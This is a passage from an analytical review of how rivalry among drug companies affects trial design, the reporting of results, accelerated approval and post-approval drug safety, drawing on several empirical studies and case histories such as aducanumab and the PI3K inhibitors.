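| Double-blind | 61.9% | 2.5 points | −0.1 to 5.1 |
| Randomised and double-blind | 61.6% | 2.5 points | −0.1 to 5.1 |
| Active control | 32.5% | 2.6 points | 0.5 to 4.7 |

All four estimates are in the same direction, though the two that involve blinding just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Kao reports that randomisation fell by 1.6 percent, or 1.5 percentage points. Only about 8 percent of trials were not randomised to begin with, so this fall increases their number by nearly a fifth.

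Kao attributes the small size of these effects to regulators' expectations, which limit how far a company can weaken a design. The last row of the small model's first table shows the same situation, where a required minimum prevents most of the effect a close rival would otherwise have on quality. This explanation is plausible for drug trials because a company that wants approval knows the FDA will examine its pivotal trials. But Kao's sample also includes trials of drugs already on sale. Companies sometimes run these trials to promote a new use and often don't have to submit them to the FDA. If regulators keep quality up, it should fall more in these trials when a rival gains ground, but the estimates don't separate the two kinds.

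Whether rivalry causes the drop in quality is less clear. A new drug may make patients harder to recruit, and randomised trials typically need more of them. Kao replies that the results hold after adjusting for the number of patients, and that blinding, which does not depend on a trial's size, also declined. This only partly answers the objection, because patients who can get a good new drug from a doctor may refuse random assignment even in a small trial. A company would then have to offer every participant the experimental drug, whether or not it was in a hurry.

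Companies also run different kinds of trials after an approval than before it. Once a good treatment exists, they may turn to patients for whom it has failed, or test their drug in combination with it. Such trials might be randomised less often for reasons unrelated to cutting corners. Kao's adjustments for phase and size would account for some of this difference, but probably not all.

Even if rivalry is the cause, companies may not be rushing. Kao interprets the change as companies becoming more secretive. Competitors can use the clear evidence from a well-designed trial once it is public, so a company under pressure has less reason to pay for one. Kao also mentions that a company may choose a weak design because it tends to make a drug look more effective. Either motive would be bad for patients.

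Kao adjusts for the length of a trial and its number of patients but does not estimate how a rival affects either. Length and size largely determine whether a trial can reveal rare or slow harms. If companies responded to a rival by running shorter and smaller trials, the estimates would not show it, because Kao compares trials of similar length and size.

The abstract of the 2025 journal version, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, focuses on whether companies report their results at all, where the effect is much larger. It does not mention trial design.

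### Keeping the results quiet

Since 2007, US law has required companies to post the results of most phase II and III trials on the public registry within a year of completion, with some exceptions. The maximum fine is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company with a successful drug. The FDA did not issue its first notice of non-compliance until April 2021. Only about 20 percent of the trials in Kao's full sample met the one-year deadline.

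Even with two years to report, companies posted results for only 41 percent of their trials. A rival's approval lowered that share by 5.3 percentage points, or 13 percent, and the companies that did report took about 5 percent longer. Before the approvals, reporting in the affected diseases had followed the same trend as elsewhere. This is better evidence that the approvals caused the change than Kao's other argument, that competitors cannot predict the date of an approval. Priority reviews in the sample took 226 days on average, with a standard deviation of 74, so a competitor who knew a review was under way could guess the date to within a few months.

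Kao estimates that without this effect, companies would have reported the results of another 1,374 trials within two years. This looks like an overestimate, because the calculation takes 13 percent of all the affected trials, when that figure applies only to the minority that would have been reported without the effect. Applying the fall of 5.3 percentage points to all the affected trials instead gives about 555.

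Companies might report less because their remaining drugs are worse and they prefer not to publicise failures. Kao tested this by separating trials of drugs that advanced to the next stage from trials of drugs that did not. Reporting fell by about six points in both groups, although the estimate for drugs that advanced is less certain. This result fits better with companies keeping information from competitors than with companies hiding failures, since good results can also show a competitor which patients to treat or which uses to try next.

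Patents may be part of the reason. Publishing a result can make it harder to patent a new use of a drug, because a competitor can later argue that the idea was already public. Measured from the patent filing date, companies reported results an average of 23 months later in diseases with a long history of many trials than in less crowded ones. This is a simple comparison between diseases, so it has the weaknesses that the natural experiment avoids.

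When the number of competing trials in a disease doubled, reporting was about 6 points lower for companies' trials, but it was also 4.4 points lower for publicly funded ones. Public researchers have no drug sales to protect, so most of this correlation may have causes other than commercial strategy. They may also be competing for credit, like the structural biologists Hill and Stein studied. The test based on approvals should be less affected by hidden differences between diseases, but it would be more convincing if Kao had shown that public researchers did not react to the same approvals.

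*Timing, modifications, and tenor of firms' mandatory R&D disclosures* (Rathee, Malik and Salandra, 2025) finds the opposite effect on speed, with companies disclosing their results more promptly under intense competition. A summary by the Rotterdam School of Management (2025) suggests that companies may do this to signal their dominance to competitors. In HEC Paris' *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation*, Vedran Capkun and Yin Wang report that competition lowers disclosure unless the company is a leader, which could partly reconcile the two studies. The explanation may be that a leading company has something to advertise and a company whose rival has just won approval does not, but this is a guess, and the effect of rivalry on the timing of disclosure remains unsettled.

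Rathee and colleagues also found that companies facing intense competition made more extensive changes to their trials' stated objectives. This may matter more for the quality of the evidence than their other result. Registering objectives in advance is meant to stop a company from measuring many things and then presenting whichever turned out best. If a useless drug is tested on five unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent, instead of the intended 5 percent. Some changes are innocent, such as clarifying how to measure an outcome, but the Rotterdam School of Management notes that companies sometimes edit their objectives after the trial has ended.

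Secrecy of this kind does not necessarily weaken the FDA's decision, because a company applying for approval must submit its trial data whether or not the public registry has them. The risk is greater outside the FDA. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for another disease without knowing that a trial for that disease went badly, and competitors may expose their own volunteers to a danger that someone else has already found.

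### Persisting or withdrawing

A company that falls behind can also give up. Kao found no significant change in the share of trials that led to the next stage (phase III for a phase II trial, approval for a phase III trial). The estimate is a rise of 0.4 percentage points from an average of 23 percent. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

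Opposite reactions can also average out to near zero. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh, in *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, looked for such reactions using 426 breakthrough designations. They followed about 12,000 phase II projects between 2010 and 2021, where a project is one drug for one disease. They compared how quickly projects moved on to phase III depending on whether a rival in the same disease had received a designation.

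These designations seem to come as a surprise. Only about 35 percent of applications succeed, and the recipient's shares rose by an average of 2.6 percent around the announcement, while rivals' shares fell by 0.1 percent. Before the designation, rivals' projects had been progressing at about the same rate as other projects. The pattern held even for drugs whose earlier patents or completed trials might have alerted competitors.

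| Rivals' phase II projects | Rate of moving to phase III after the designation |
|---|---|
| All | No significant change |
| In less crowded diseases | About 50% higher |
| In more crowded diseases | 23% lower |
| In more crowded diseases, with a different mechanism from the leader's | About 35% lower |

Garfinkel and Hammoudeh explain the split by what a company can gain from catching up with the leader. It can still earn a lot if the disease has few competitors, but in a crowded field it would share the sales with several others, so stopping often makes more sense. Projects that shared a mechanism with the leading drug were more likely to continue, presumably because the designation was partly good news for them.

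Hepatitis C is the main example. Before 2013, it had more than ten approved treatments. Most were based on interferon, which cured about 45 percent of patients over 6 to 12 months. In 2013, Harvoni, a Gilead Sciences drug that cured more than 95 percent in 12 weeks, received a designation. Companies then started over 30 new projects for the disease. More than half of these shared a target with Harvoni, and only one used interferon. Interferon had become obsolete, so it would be odd to regard its abandonment as a failure of testing.

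The results held when Garfinkel and Hammoudeh left out cancer drugs, which received about half of the designations, and when they measured crowding in several other ways. An earlier version of their study found an overall decline in progress to phase III, and Kao discusses why the two studies disagreed. In the later version, the average effect is close to zero, as in Kao's study, so most of the disagreement is gone.

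It is unclear whether the faster progress in less crowded diseases reflects weaker safety testing. Companies may have moved to phase III at a 50 percent higher rate because they dropped fewer projects, or because they ended phase II sooner, with fewer patients or less follow-up. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh treat progress as a sign of innovation and do not examine the evidence companies had when they started phase III.

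The slowdown in crowded diseases is easier to interpret. It suggests that companies sometimes respond to a strong rival by testing fewer drugs, which is different from testing each drug less carefully. Companies that had much at stake in a crowded disease also started more new projects afterwards, mainly in less crowded diseases. The comparison to a simple race is therefore limited, because a drug company can usually work on other diseases.

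### Paying executives to take risks

A companion study, *Competition and Executive Compensation* (Garfinkel, Hammoudeh and colleagues, 2025), examines whether boards change chief executives' incentives when a rival gets ahead. It focuses on companies whose shares did badly when a rival received a breakthrough designation. The following year, these companies raised the value of the stock options they gave their chief executives by about 17 percent relative to other companies. Grants of ordinary shares fell, and salaries stayed about the same.

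A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a price set today. The option is worth a lot if the share price doubles, and the executive can leave it unused if the price collapses. Options therefore encourage bets that an executive paid in ordinary shares might avoid.

The badly hit companies started more new drug projects, including more that relied on technology new to them, and the shift was largest where option pay had risen most. But Garfinkel and colleagues say they cannot establish that the options caused it. A board that has already decided on a riskier strategy may change pay to match. The 17 percent figure also appears to come from the broadest definition of a badly hit company. Under that definition, these companies' pay sometimes differed from that of other companies even before they were classified that way. Narrower definitions avoid that problem and give larger increases.

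This is risk-taking in the choice of projects, not in how companies test them. The badly hit companies also started more projects in diseases where development usually takes a long time, which seems unlikely for a company trying to reach the market as fast as possible. The options could still give an executive a reason to cut a trial short later, when the share price depends on one drug, but the study does not examine that.

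### When a drug fails

Rivals also produce information, some of which improves decisions about safety. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied what companies did with their phase II projects between 1997 and 2014 after a competitor's project failed. A failure makes the market more attractive by removing a competitor, but it may also be a warning, particularly if the two drugs work in the same way.

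A simplified example shows how these effects can offset each other. Suppose a company must spend $100 million to finish developing a drug that has a 40 percent chance of success and would earn $400 million if it succeeded. The expected profit is $60 million (0.4 × 400 − 100). Now a competitor's drug for the same disease fails, which raises the possible earnings to $480 million. If the failed drug worked by a different mechanism, the chance of success stays at 40 percent and the expected profit rises to $92 million. If it worked by the same mechanism, the company might cut its estimate of success to 20 percent. The expected profit would then become a loss of $4 million, and the company should stop development.

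Companies in Krieger's data reacted mostly to the warning:

| The failed drug | Effect on the rate at which a company ended its own project |
|---|---|
| Any competing drug | Negligible |
| Same mechanism | 23% higher |
| Same mechanism, different disease | 18% higher |
| Same mechanism, same disease | More than doubled |
| Different mechanism, same disease | No change on average |

Two similar drugs might also fail at around the same time without either company learning from the other. Krieger's results held in several checks that focused on projects less likely to have ended for reasons unrelated to a competitor. Companies reacted less to any news about competitors when their own projects were in the final stage of trials. By then a company may have better evidence of its own, though it has also spent more and may be reluctant to stop.

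Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have spent 1,683 more project-quarters on phase II trials, an increase of 3.7 percent. Not all the failures in the study were due to harm, so this is not a count of dangerous trials avoided. But companies should be able to learn about safety in the same way. If one drug damages the liver, the maker of a similar drug has a reason to look for the same problem or stop its own trials.

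A field with many similar drugs could learn about a shared danger quickly, but only if companies find out what happened in one another's trials. Kao's results are more worrying on this point, because the same competition gives each company a reason to keep quiet. Competitors may hear that a project has ended without seeing the detailed results. They then know that something went wrong, but not which patients were harmed or at what dose.

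Companies also react to their own failures. *Rushed Innovation* (Hermosilla, 2021) found that drugs companies licensed soon after a phase III failure were less likely to reach the market. A company that needs to replace an important drug may examine another company's drug less carefully than usual before buying the rights. It may also have to settle for whatever is for sale at the time, which would produce the same result even if it chose carefully.

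Hermosilla's finding is useful evidence that pressure can lead to worse decisions in this industry. But the pressure came from a gap in the company's own plans and would have existed without a close competitor. The outcome measured is also the drug's commercial fate, which doesn't show whether its trials were sound. A company may choose a weak drug in haste and still test it well, and if the trials keep the drug off the market, it cannot harm the patients who would have bought it.

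## Surrogate endpoints and early approval in crowded drug classes

Kao's measures of trial quality leave out the choice of endpoint, although that choice could save a hurried company the most time. There is good evidence that long trials discourage companies, but it comes from a study of patents, not competitors.

### The patent clock

A US patent lasts 20 years from the application date, and drug companies usually apply when they discover a compound, long before they can sell it. Each year of trials therefore uses up a year of protected sales. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials. One enrolled men whose cancer had spread, few of whom would live five years, and took 3 years. The other enrolled men with early cancer and took 18 years. If both trials had started on the day of the patent application, with no other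 delays, the first treatment would have had 17 years of protection left and the second only 2. A company paid for the first trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the second.

To see whether this pattern was general, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates.

| Stage of cancer | Patients alive after five years | Trials |
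|---|---|---|
| Metastatic (spread to distant parts of the body) | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Localised | About 70% | 6,083 |

Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across 201 groups of patients, defined by cancer type and stage, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials.

Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers have fewer trials because there are fewer promising ideas for treating them. They looked at blood cancers, for which the FDA has long accepted a surrogate endpoint, remission, which doctors judge from blood and bone marrow samples. In their sample, 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with 53 percent for other cancers. Among blood cancers, trials were no rarer for those with higher survival rates. Overall, blood cancers had 112 percent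 more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. But among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, the two groups had similar numbers of trials, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are just easier to study.

Public funders also prefer quick results, but less strongly. When survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and 13 percent fewer company trials. The companies' decline was therefore about 50 percent larger than the public funders'. Budish and colleagues report 35 percent, which is the gap divided by the companies' decline. Limited patent terms or impatient managers and investors could explain the difference, and the study cannot separate the two.

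Budish and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if trials for other cancers had been as short as those for blood cancers. Among Americans diagnosed in 2003, five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, a gain of about 1.07 years of life per patient, or 890,000 years in total. They value this gain at $89 billion, with a confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. Even that wide range depends on lung or breast cancer having a surrogate as good as remission in leukaemia, where doctors can count the cancer cells directly.

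This evidence concerns drugs that companies never developed, not drugs they tested badly. A company with no competitors would face the same time pressure. A rival probably adds to that pressure by making delay even more expensive, but Budish and colleagues did not measure rivalry.

### When a rival closes the route

Rivalry and endpoints are directly linked in accelerated approval, because a drug's eligibility depends on what else is on the market. The FDA's *Expedited Programs for Serious Conditions* (2014) reserves this route for drugs that address an unmet medical need. If a treatment already exists, a new drug generally has to offer something more, such as a larger benefit, less serious side effects or an effect in patients whom the existing treatment has failed. A new mechanism is sometimes enough. An existing treatment counts as "available therapy" if the FDA has approved it for the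 same use and it is relevant to current US practice.

The FDA usually does not count a rival's drug with accelerated approval as available therapy until a later trial confirms its benefit. It prefers to have several such drugs in case one fails its confirmatory trial. The agency decides which therapies are available while it reviews an application, not when the company designs its trial. A company can therefore spend years on a trial with a surrogate endpoint and lose access to accelerated approval just before the decision because a rival's drug has won full approval. The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance on accelerated approval, keeps these definitions.

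This happened to Agenus, which had applied for accelerated approval of balstilimab to treat cervical cancer that had progressed after chemotherapy. Merck's Keytruda, which has the same mechanism, had held accelerated approval for this use since 2018. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Agenus withdraws BLA for balstilimab in metastatic cervical cancer* reports that the FDA gave Keytruda full approval on 13 October 2021 and then recommended that Agenus withdraw its application. According to Fierce Biotech's *Agenus withdraws cervical cancer application for balstilimab*, the full approval came four months before the FDA's target date, on the day Agenus was due to meet the agency.

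Balstilimab had shrunk tumours in 14 percent of patients, compared with about 12 percent for Keytruda in an earlier trial. Agenus argued that its drug still met a need in patients whose tumours lacked a protein called PD-L1, because Keytruda's approval did not cover them. Among these patients, 9 percent had responded to balstilimab and none to Keytruda, but the Keytruda result came from only 21 people. If Keytruda's true response rate were also 9 percent, a group that size would have about a 14 percent chance of showing no responses (0.91^21), so balstilimab's advantage may have been luck.

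Agenus withdrew the application and cancelled its confirmatory trial in this population, which saved it $100 million. The withdrawal protected patients from a drug with an unproven benefit, but the cancelled trial could have shown whether the drug extended their lives. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval Roadblock* calls such cases rare and notes that the FDA took less than two months to review Keytruda, when Agenus had counted on six. A company can also lose other advantages when a rival succeeds, including its breakthrough therapy designation, according to the Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval Conversion Could Mean 'Breakthrough' Loss*.

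The rule probably weakens the evidence in some ways and strengthens it in others. Before the leader's benefit is confirmed, followers have a reason to apply early with surrogate data. The leader has a reason to finish its confirmatory trial, because full approval can shut followers out of early approval. After that, a follower has to show an improvement or meet the standard for regular approval, which usually takes a better trial. One case can't show which effect is larger.

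### How accelerated approvals turned out

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers all 167 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them (61 percent) to regular approval, 31 (19 percent) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20 percent) were still unconfirmed. The final share of withdrawals will be between 19 and 39 percent, depending on how many of the unconfirmed uses are withdrawn. A withdrawal often removes only one use of a drug, which stays on sale for others.

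The trials behind these approvals were small. For the 133 uses that had been converted or withdrawn, the median trial had 130 patients, 68 percent of the trials had no comparison group, and 84 percent mainly measured how many patients' cancers responded. Of the 31 withdrawals, 12 were for lack of benefit, 9 for missing confirmatory data, and 10 for concerns about safety, efficacy or both.

A drug can convert to regular approval without evidence that it extends life, because companies often use surrogates in the confirmatory trial as well. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only 20 percent of the uses the FDA confirmed between 1992 and 2017 had improved survival. In cancer, more surrogate-based approvals are regular than accelerated. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*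 describes a 2026 study in which most approvals for adult cancers over two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on surrogate evidence. Companies do not have the same duty to confirm the benefit after these approvals.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025, the FDA had taken safety action on 36 of them (69 percent), at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions were new entries in the warnings section of the label. Six drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

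Mooghali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group, so the 69 percent does not show that accelerated approval makes drugs less safe. Cancer drugs are often toxic however they are approved. The number of safety actions also depends on how hard people look for harm. Of the 13 drugs for which the FDA had required a confirmatory trial to include a safety analysis, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39.

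A fair test would compare these drugs with new cancer drugs that received regular approval in the same years. The two groups should be similar in how ill their patients are, how many people use the drugs, how long the drugs have been on the market and what share are first-in-class. A difference between the groups would still only be evidence that the approval pathway matters. To test whether competition matters, researchers would also have to compare accelerated approvals that had a close competitor with those that did not.

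### Four similar drugs for blood cancer

PI3K inhibitors block an enzyme that some blood cancer cells need to grow and survive. Between 2014 and 2021, the FDA gave four of them accelerated approval for slow-growing lymphomas. It based these approvals mainly on the share of patients whose tumours shrank in trials without a comparison group.

| Drug | Accelerated approval | What happened to the lymphoma uses |
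|---|---|---|
| Idelalisib (Gilead) | 2014 | Gilead withdrew them in 2022 after struggling to enrol patients in the confirmatory trial |
| Copanlisib (Bayer) | 2017 | Bayer withdrew the drug after a confirmatory trial failed in 2023 |
| Duvelisib (Verastem) | 2018 | A later owner withdrew the use in 2021 without completing the required trial |
| Umbralisib (TG Therapeutics) | 2021 | TG Therapeutics withdrew the drug in 2022 after a leukaemia trial suggested a higher risk of death |

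In April 2022, the FDA showed its outside advisers data from several randomised trials of these drugs. Patients who took them went longer without their cancer growing, but there were signs that they died sooner. The advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future approvals of such drugs for blood cancers should be based on randomised trials.

Suppose that among 1,000 patients, a drug cuts deaths from cancer from 100 to 80 but raises deaths from infections and other side effects from 20 to 50. The cancer results look good, but total deaths rise from 120 to 130. A small trial without a comparison group would probably miss this, because some very ill patients die whatever they take.

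Rivalry may have contributed in two ways. Idelalisib's unconfirmed approval did not count as available therapy, so each later drug could still use the same route. Gilead also said that new treatments had made it harder to enrol patients in its confirmatory trial. But neither factor required the FDA to accept trials without a comparison group. In 2016, before the FDA approved the other three drugs, Gilead stopped several idelalisib trials because of deaths and serious infections. The makers of the later drugs could argue that a different molecule might be safer, and a randomised trial would have tested that.

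A blood cancer drug can run into similar trouble even in an uncrowded class. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) describes Mylotarg, the first drug of its kind, which received accelerated approval for leukaemia in 2000. The confirmatory trial did not start until 2004 and stopped early after it showed no benefit and some patients died from the drug's toxicity. Pfizer withdrew the drug in 2010. In 2017, the FDA approved a lower dose that new trials had shown to extend survival.

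### Aducanumab and its rivals

Biogen's aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Biogen initially sought approval through two large trials that tested patients' memory, thinking and daily functioning, rather than by measuring only amyloid. It stopped both trials in 2019 when an early analysis predicted failure. Later data suggested that a high dose had slowed decline in one trial but not in the other. None of the FDA's outside advisers voted to accept the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked.

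The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. After months of considering regular approval, it switched to accelerated approval on the grounds that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Herder reports that the drug initially cost $56,000 a year and that the FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial. The clinical evidence of effectiveness was weak and contradictory, but Herder goes too far in saying there was none, since one trial was positive.

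Aducanumab had two close rivals, Eisai's lecanemab and Eli Lilly's donanemab. Within three weeks of aducanumab's approval, the FDA had given both a breakthrough therapy designation. Lilly said it would apply for accelerated approval using a phase II trial, and Eisai started a similar application that September. Both companies seem to have been responding to a rival's success, but the approval had also shown them that the FDA would accept amyloid as a surrogate endpoint, so a company with no competitors might have applied just as quickly.

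Eisai and Lilly both completed their large trials with clinical outcomes. Eisai's lecanemab won accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval that July, after an 18-month trial of about 1,800 people found 27 percent slower decline. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and some doctors doubt that patients would notice it. The FDA refused Lilly's donanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 because too few people had taken it for a year, then fully approved it in July 2024 after the larger trial. The refusal is a rare example of a regulator demanding longer exposure from a company in a close race.

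In April 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, also limited coverage of amyloid antibodies with accelerated approval to patients in randomised trials, but promised broader coverage for antibodies with full approval. The policy made it much less profitable for a company to stop after showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint. Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024, ended its confirmatory trial and concentrated on lecanemab, which it was developing with Eisai.

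The FDA had not approved a new type of Alzheimer's drug since 2003, and patient groups campaigned for aducanumab. Demand from patients can also make an approval hard to reverse. The FDA moved to withdraw its approval of Avastin for breast cancer after a confirmatory trial had disappointing results. Patients and their families challenged the move at a public hearing, and one FDA official described the episode to Herder as "Armageddon".

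Patient demand helps explain the pressure to approve aducanumab, but the FDA chose to accept amyloid reduction as sufficient evidence. Rivalry best explains how quickly Lilly and Eisai tried to follow, and perhaps why Biogen dropped aducanumab. It does not explain the weak endpoint, since Biogen had already run the longer trials.

### What good surrogates have achieved

HIV drugs are the best argument for surrogate endpoints. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, partly because people with AIDS were dying while they waited for trials. Between December 1995 and March 1996, it approved three competing companies' drugs that block an enzyme called HIV protease, based mostly on blood tests. US deaths from AIDS fell by more than 40 percent between 1996 and 1997 as patients combined these drugs with older ones. Many more people would have died if the FDA had required a few more years of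 trials.

But an earlier HIV surrogate, the count of immune cells, had misled doctors. A large European trial published in 1994 found that starting the drug AZT early raised patients' counts without helping them live longer. The amount of virus in the blood tracked what mattered to patients much better, so three companies could race on that measure without much harm.

Heart disease has a similar history. Budish and colleagues point out that blood pressure and cholesterol became accepted surrogates after the Framingham Heart Study, a publicly funded project that followed people for decades. Almost all the main heart drugs then reached the market before trials had shown that they prevented deaths or heart attacks. No company has much reason to pay for a study like Framingham, because its competitors would get the same benefit.

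The record in cancer is less impressive but still includes large gains. Naci and colleagues estimate that Medicare patients gained 76,164 years of life between 2012 and 2022 from early access to drugs with accelerated approval. Three approvals accounted for 68 percent of the gain, and more than half of the 178,708 patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. These figures leave out younger patients and any improvement in quality of life. They also count only the benefit of getting a drug sooner, while Budish and colleagues' much larger estimate counts the benefit lost because some drugs were never developed.

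Regulators may be able to keep most of the gains from early approval while approving fewer weak drugs. In Tibau and colleagues' data, uses whose early results showed little benefit had 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal. Uses with a breakthrough therapy designation had about a quarter of the odds of withdrawal of uses without one. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) found that the most beneficial drugs tended to be confirmed soonest, so a long delay is a warning sign.

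### Earlier confirmation, fewer trials

The FDA's recent changes tighten some requirements and loosen others. A law passed at the end of 2022 lets the agency require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Draft guidance from January 2025 indicates that "under way" will generally mean the company has begun enrolling patients. Early enrolment matters in a crowded field because, as Herder notes, doctors are less likely to send patients to a trial once a drug for the same condition is on sale. Confirmatory trials had not begun for a quarter of the approvals that Tibau and colleagues examined. Among uses that were later withdrawn, the median time to withdrawal was 7.3 years if the trial had not begun by the time of approval and 3.8 years if it had.

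For regular approval, the FDA has been moving towards accepting a single pivotal trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reports that since 2017 new drugs have most often been approved on the basis of one study. By December 2026, Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* was describing one trial as the FDA's standard. It is unclear how stable the agency's current policies are. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reports that in 2026 the agency partly reversed policies announced under Martin Makary, who became commissioner in 2025.

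At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in both of two independent trials. Requiring only one trial can also halve the number of people in whom a rare harm might appear, unless the company makes that trial larger. A company with time to spare might enlarge the trial or run a second one anyway.

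A company with a close rival is more likely to stop at the new minimum. In the small race model, if the required quality fell from 0.8 to 0.7, a developer with a close rival would drop to 0.7 and one with a distant rival would stay at 0.83. The gap between them would grow from 0.03 to 0.13. If drug companies behave this way, the effect of rivalry on testing should be easier to see in drugs approved under the one-trial standard.

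## Safety after approval in first and later drugs of a class

If companies in a close race test their drugs less well, some of the harms they miss should emerge after approval. Researchers have compared the safety of first-in-class and later drugs after approval, mostly to learn whether new mechanisms bring new dangers. The comparison also bears on racing, since the first drug in a class won the race to approval.

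### Counting withdrawals and warnings

The most obvious measure of harm is the number of drugs that leave the market. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA banned 78 of them, and manufacturers stopped selling the other 88. Neither figure is a count of dangerous drugs. Some manufacturers acted because of harm, such as liver damage from sitaxentan, while others had lost their customers to better drugs. The maker of the anaesthetic thiopental stopped selling it because US prisons used it in executions. Some of the classifications are also debatable. The painkiller rofecoxib is listed as banned, although its maker, Merck, withdrew it.

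Removing a drug can also turn out to be a mistake. Doxylamine, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy, left the market in 1983 after lawsuits over birth defects. Researchers later disproved the link, and the drug returned in 2013. Tegaserod, for irritable bowel syndrome, left in 2007 because of heart attacks and strokes, then returned in 2019 for women only.

Safety withdrawals are rare, though estimates vary. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) gives a count for Canada and cites older figures for the United States and Europe. *Post-approval safety issues with innovative drugs* (Mol, Arnardottir and colleagues, 2013) covers a later group of European drugs, and *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* (PCOM Library) gives more recent US figures.

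| Where and when regulators approved the drugs | Withdrawn | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1975–1999 | 16 of 548 | 2.9% | Lexchin |
| Canada, 1990–2009 | 22 of 528 | 4.2% | Lexchin |
| Europe, 1999–2009 | 16 of 289 | 5.5% | Lexchin |
| Europe, 1999–2011 | 5 of 279 | 1.8% | Mol and colleagues |
| United States, 2001–2010 | 3 of 222 | 1.4% | PCOM Library |

The two European counts cover nearly the same years but differ by a factor of three, presumably because the researchers selected drugs or defined withdrawals differently. The Canadian count includes two drugs withdrawn because they did not work well enough and one withdrawn over concerns about how its trials were conducted.

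Recent drugs also look safer than they are because withdrawals often come years after approval. Lexchin found a median of three and a half years between approval and withdrawal, but one drug stayed on the market for 21 years. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products*, a worldwide review, reports a median of 10 years for drugs launched after 1960.

After approval, the 222 US drugs in the table received 61 boxed warnings and had only three withdrawals. But the FDA often applies one warning to a whole class of drugs, so ten warnings may reflect a single discovery. For example, all the members of one large group of blood pressure drugs carry a boxed warning about birth defects. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, found 626 drugs with boxed warnings, a substantial proportion of them in a few large classes.

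### Use, monitoring and alternatives

More of a drug's harms become known as more people take it. Păcurariu, Hoeve and colleagues (2017), in *Is patient exposure preapproval and postapproval a determinant of the timing*, found this among innovative drugs in Europe. Drugs with more than 1,000 patient-years of use after approval (one patient-year is one person taking the drug for a year) had new safety issues at 2.4 times the rate of less-used drugs. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, which covers US drugs submitted between 1981 and 2006, similarly links early prescription volume to boxed warnings.

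Păcurariu and colleagues found no association between later safety issues and the number of people who had taken a drug before approval. This is some evidence against the idea that larger trials prevent later safety issues. But companies may test a drug in more people when they expect trouble, which would hide the benefit of larger trials.

Withdrawals also depend on how well drugs are monitored after approval. Canada received 4,663 reports of adverse reactions in 1998 and 41,923 in 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. Yet the share of new drugs that Canada eventually withdrew stayed at about 4 percent. Lexchin suggests that review before approval may have become less strict. The opposite seems more likely, because if monitoring catches a larger share of dangerous drugs and withdrawals do not rise, fewer dangerous drugs are probably being approved. Alternatively, the extra reports may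 rarely have revealed anything new.

Finally, regulators remove a drug more readily when patients have alternatives. Bindel and Seifert's list of removals includes 13 painkillers that block COX enzymes and 10 fluoroquinolone antibiotics, but relatively few cancer drugs. The painkillers and antibiotics are probably no more toxic than cancer drugs, but they have many users, so rare harms are detected, and many substitutes, so patients lose little when one is removed. The same is probably true of crowded drug classes in general, which could make drugs from close races look more dangerous than they are.

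### First-in-class drugs in Canada

*How Safe and Innovative Are First-in-Class Drugs Approved by Health Canada* (Lexchin, 2016) compared 98 first-in-class drugs with 194 other drugs approved between 1997 and 2012. The outcome measured was whether a drug received a serious safety warning after approval or was withdrawn.

| | First-in-class drugs | Other new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer and immune-system drugs | 16 of 35 (46%) | 12 of 35 (34%) |
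| All other drugs | 17 of 63 (27%) | 37 of 159 (23%) |
| Total | 33 of 98 (34%) | 49 of 194 (25%) |

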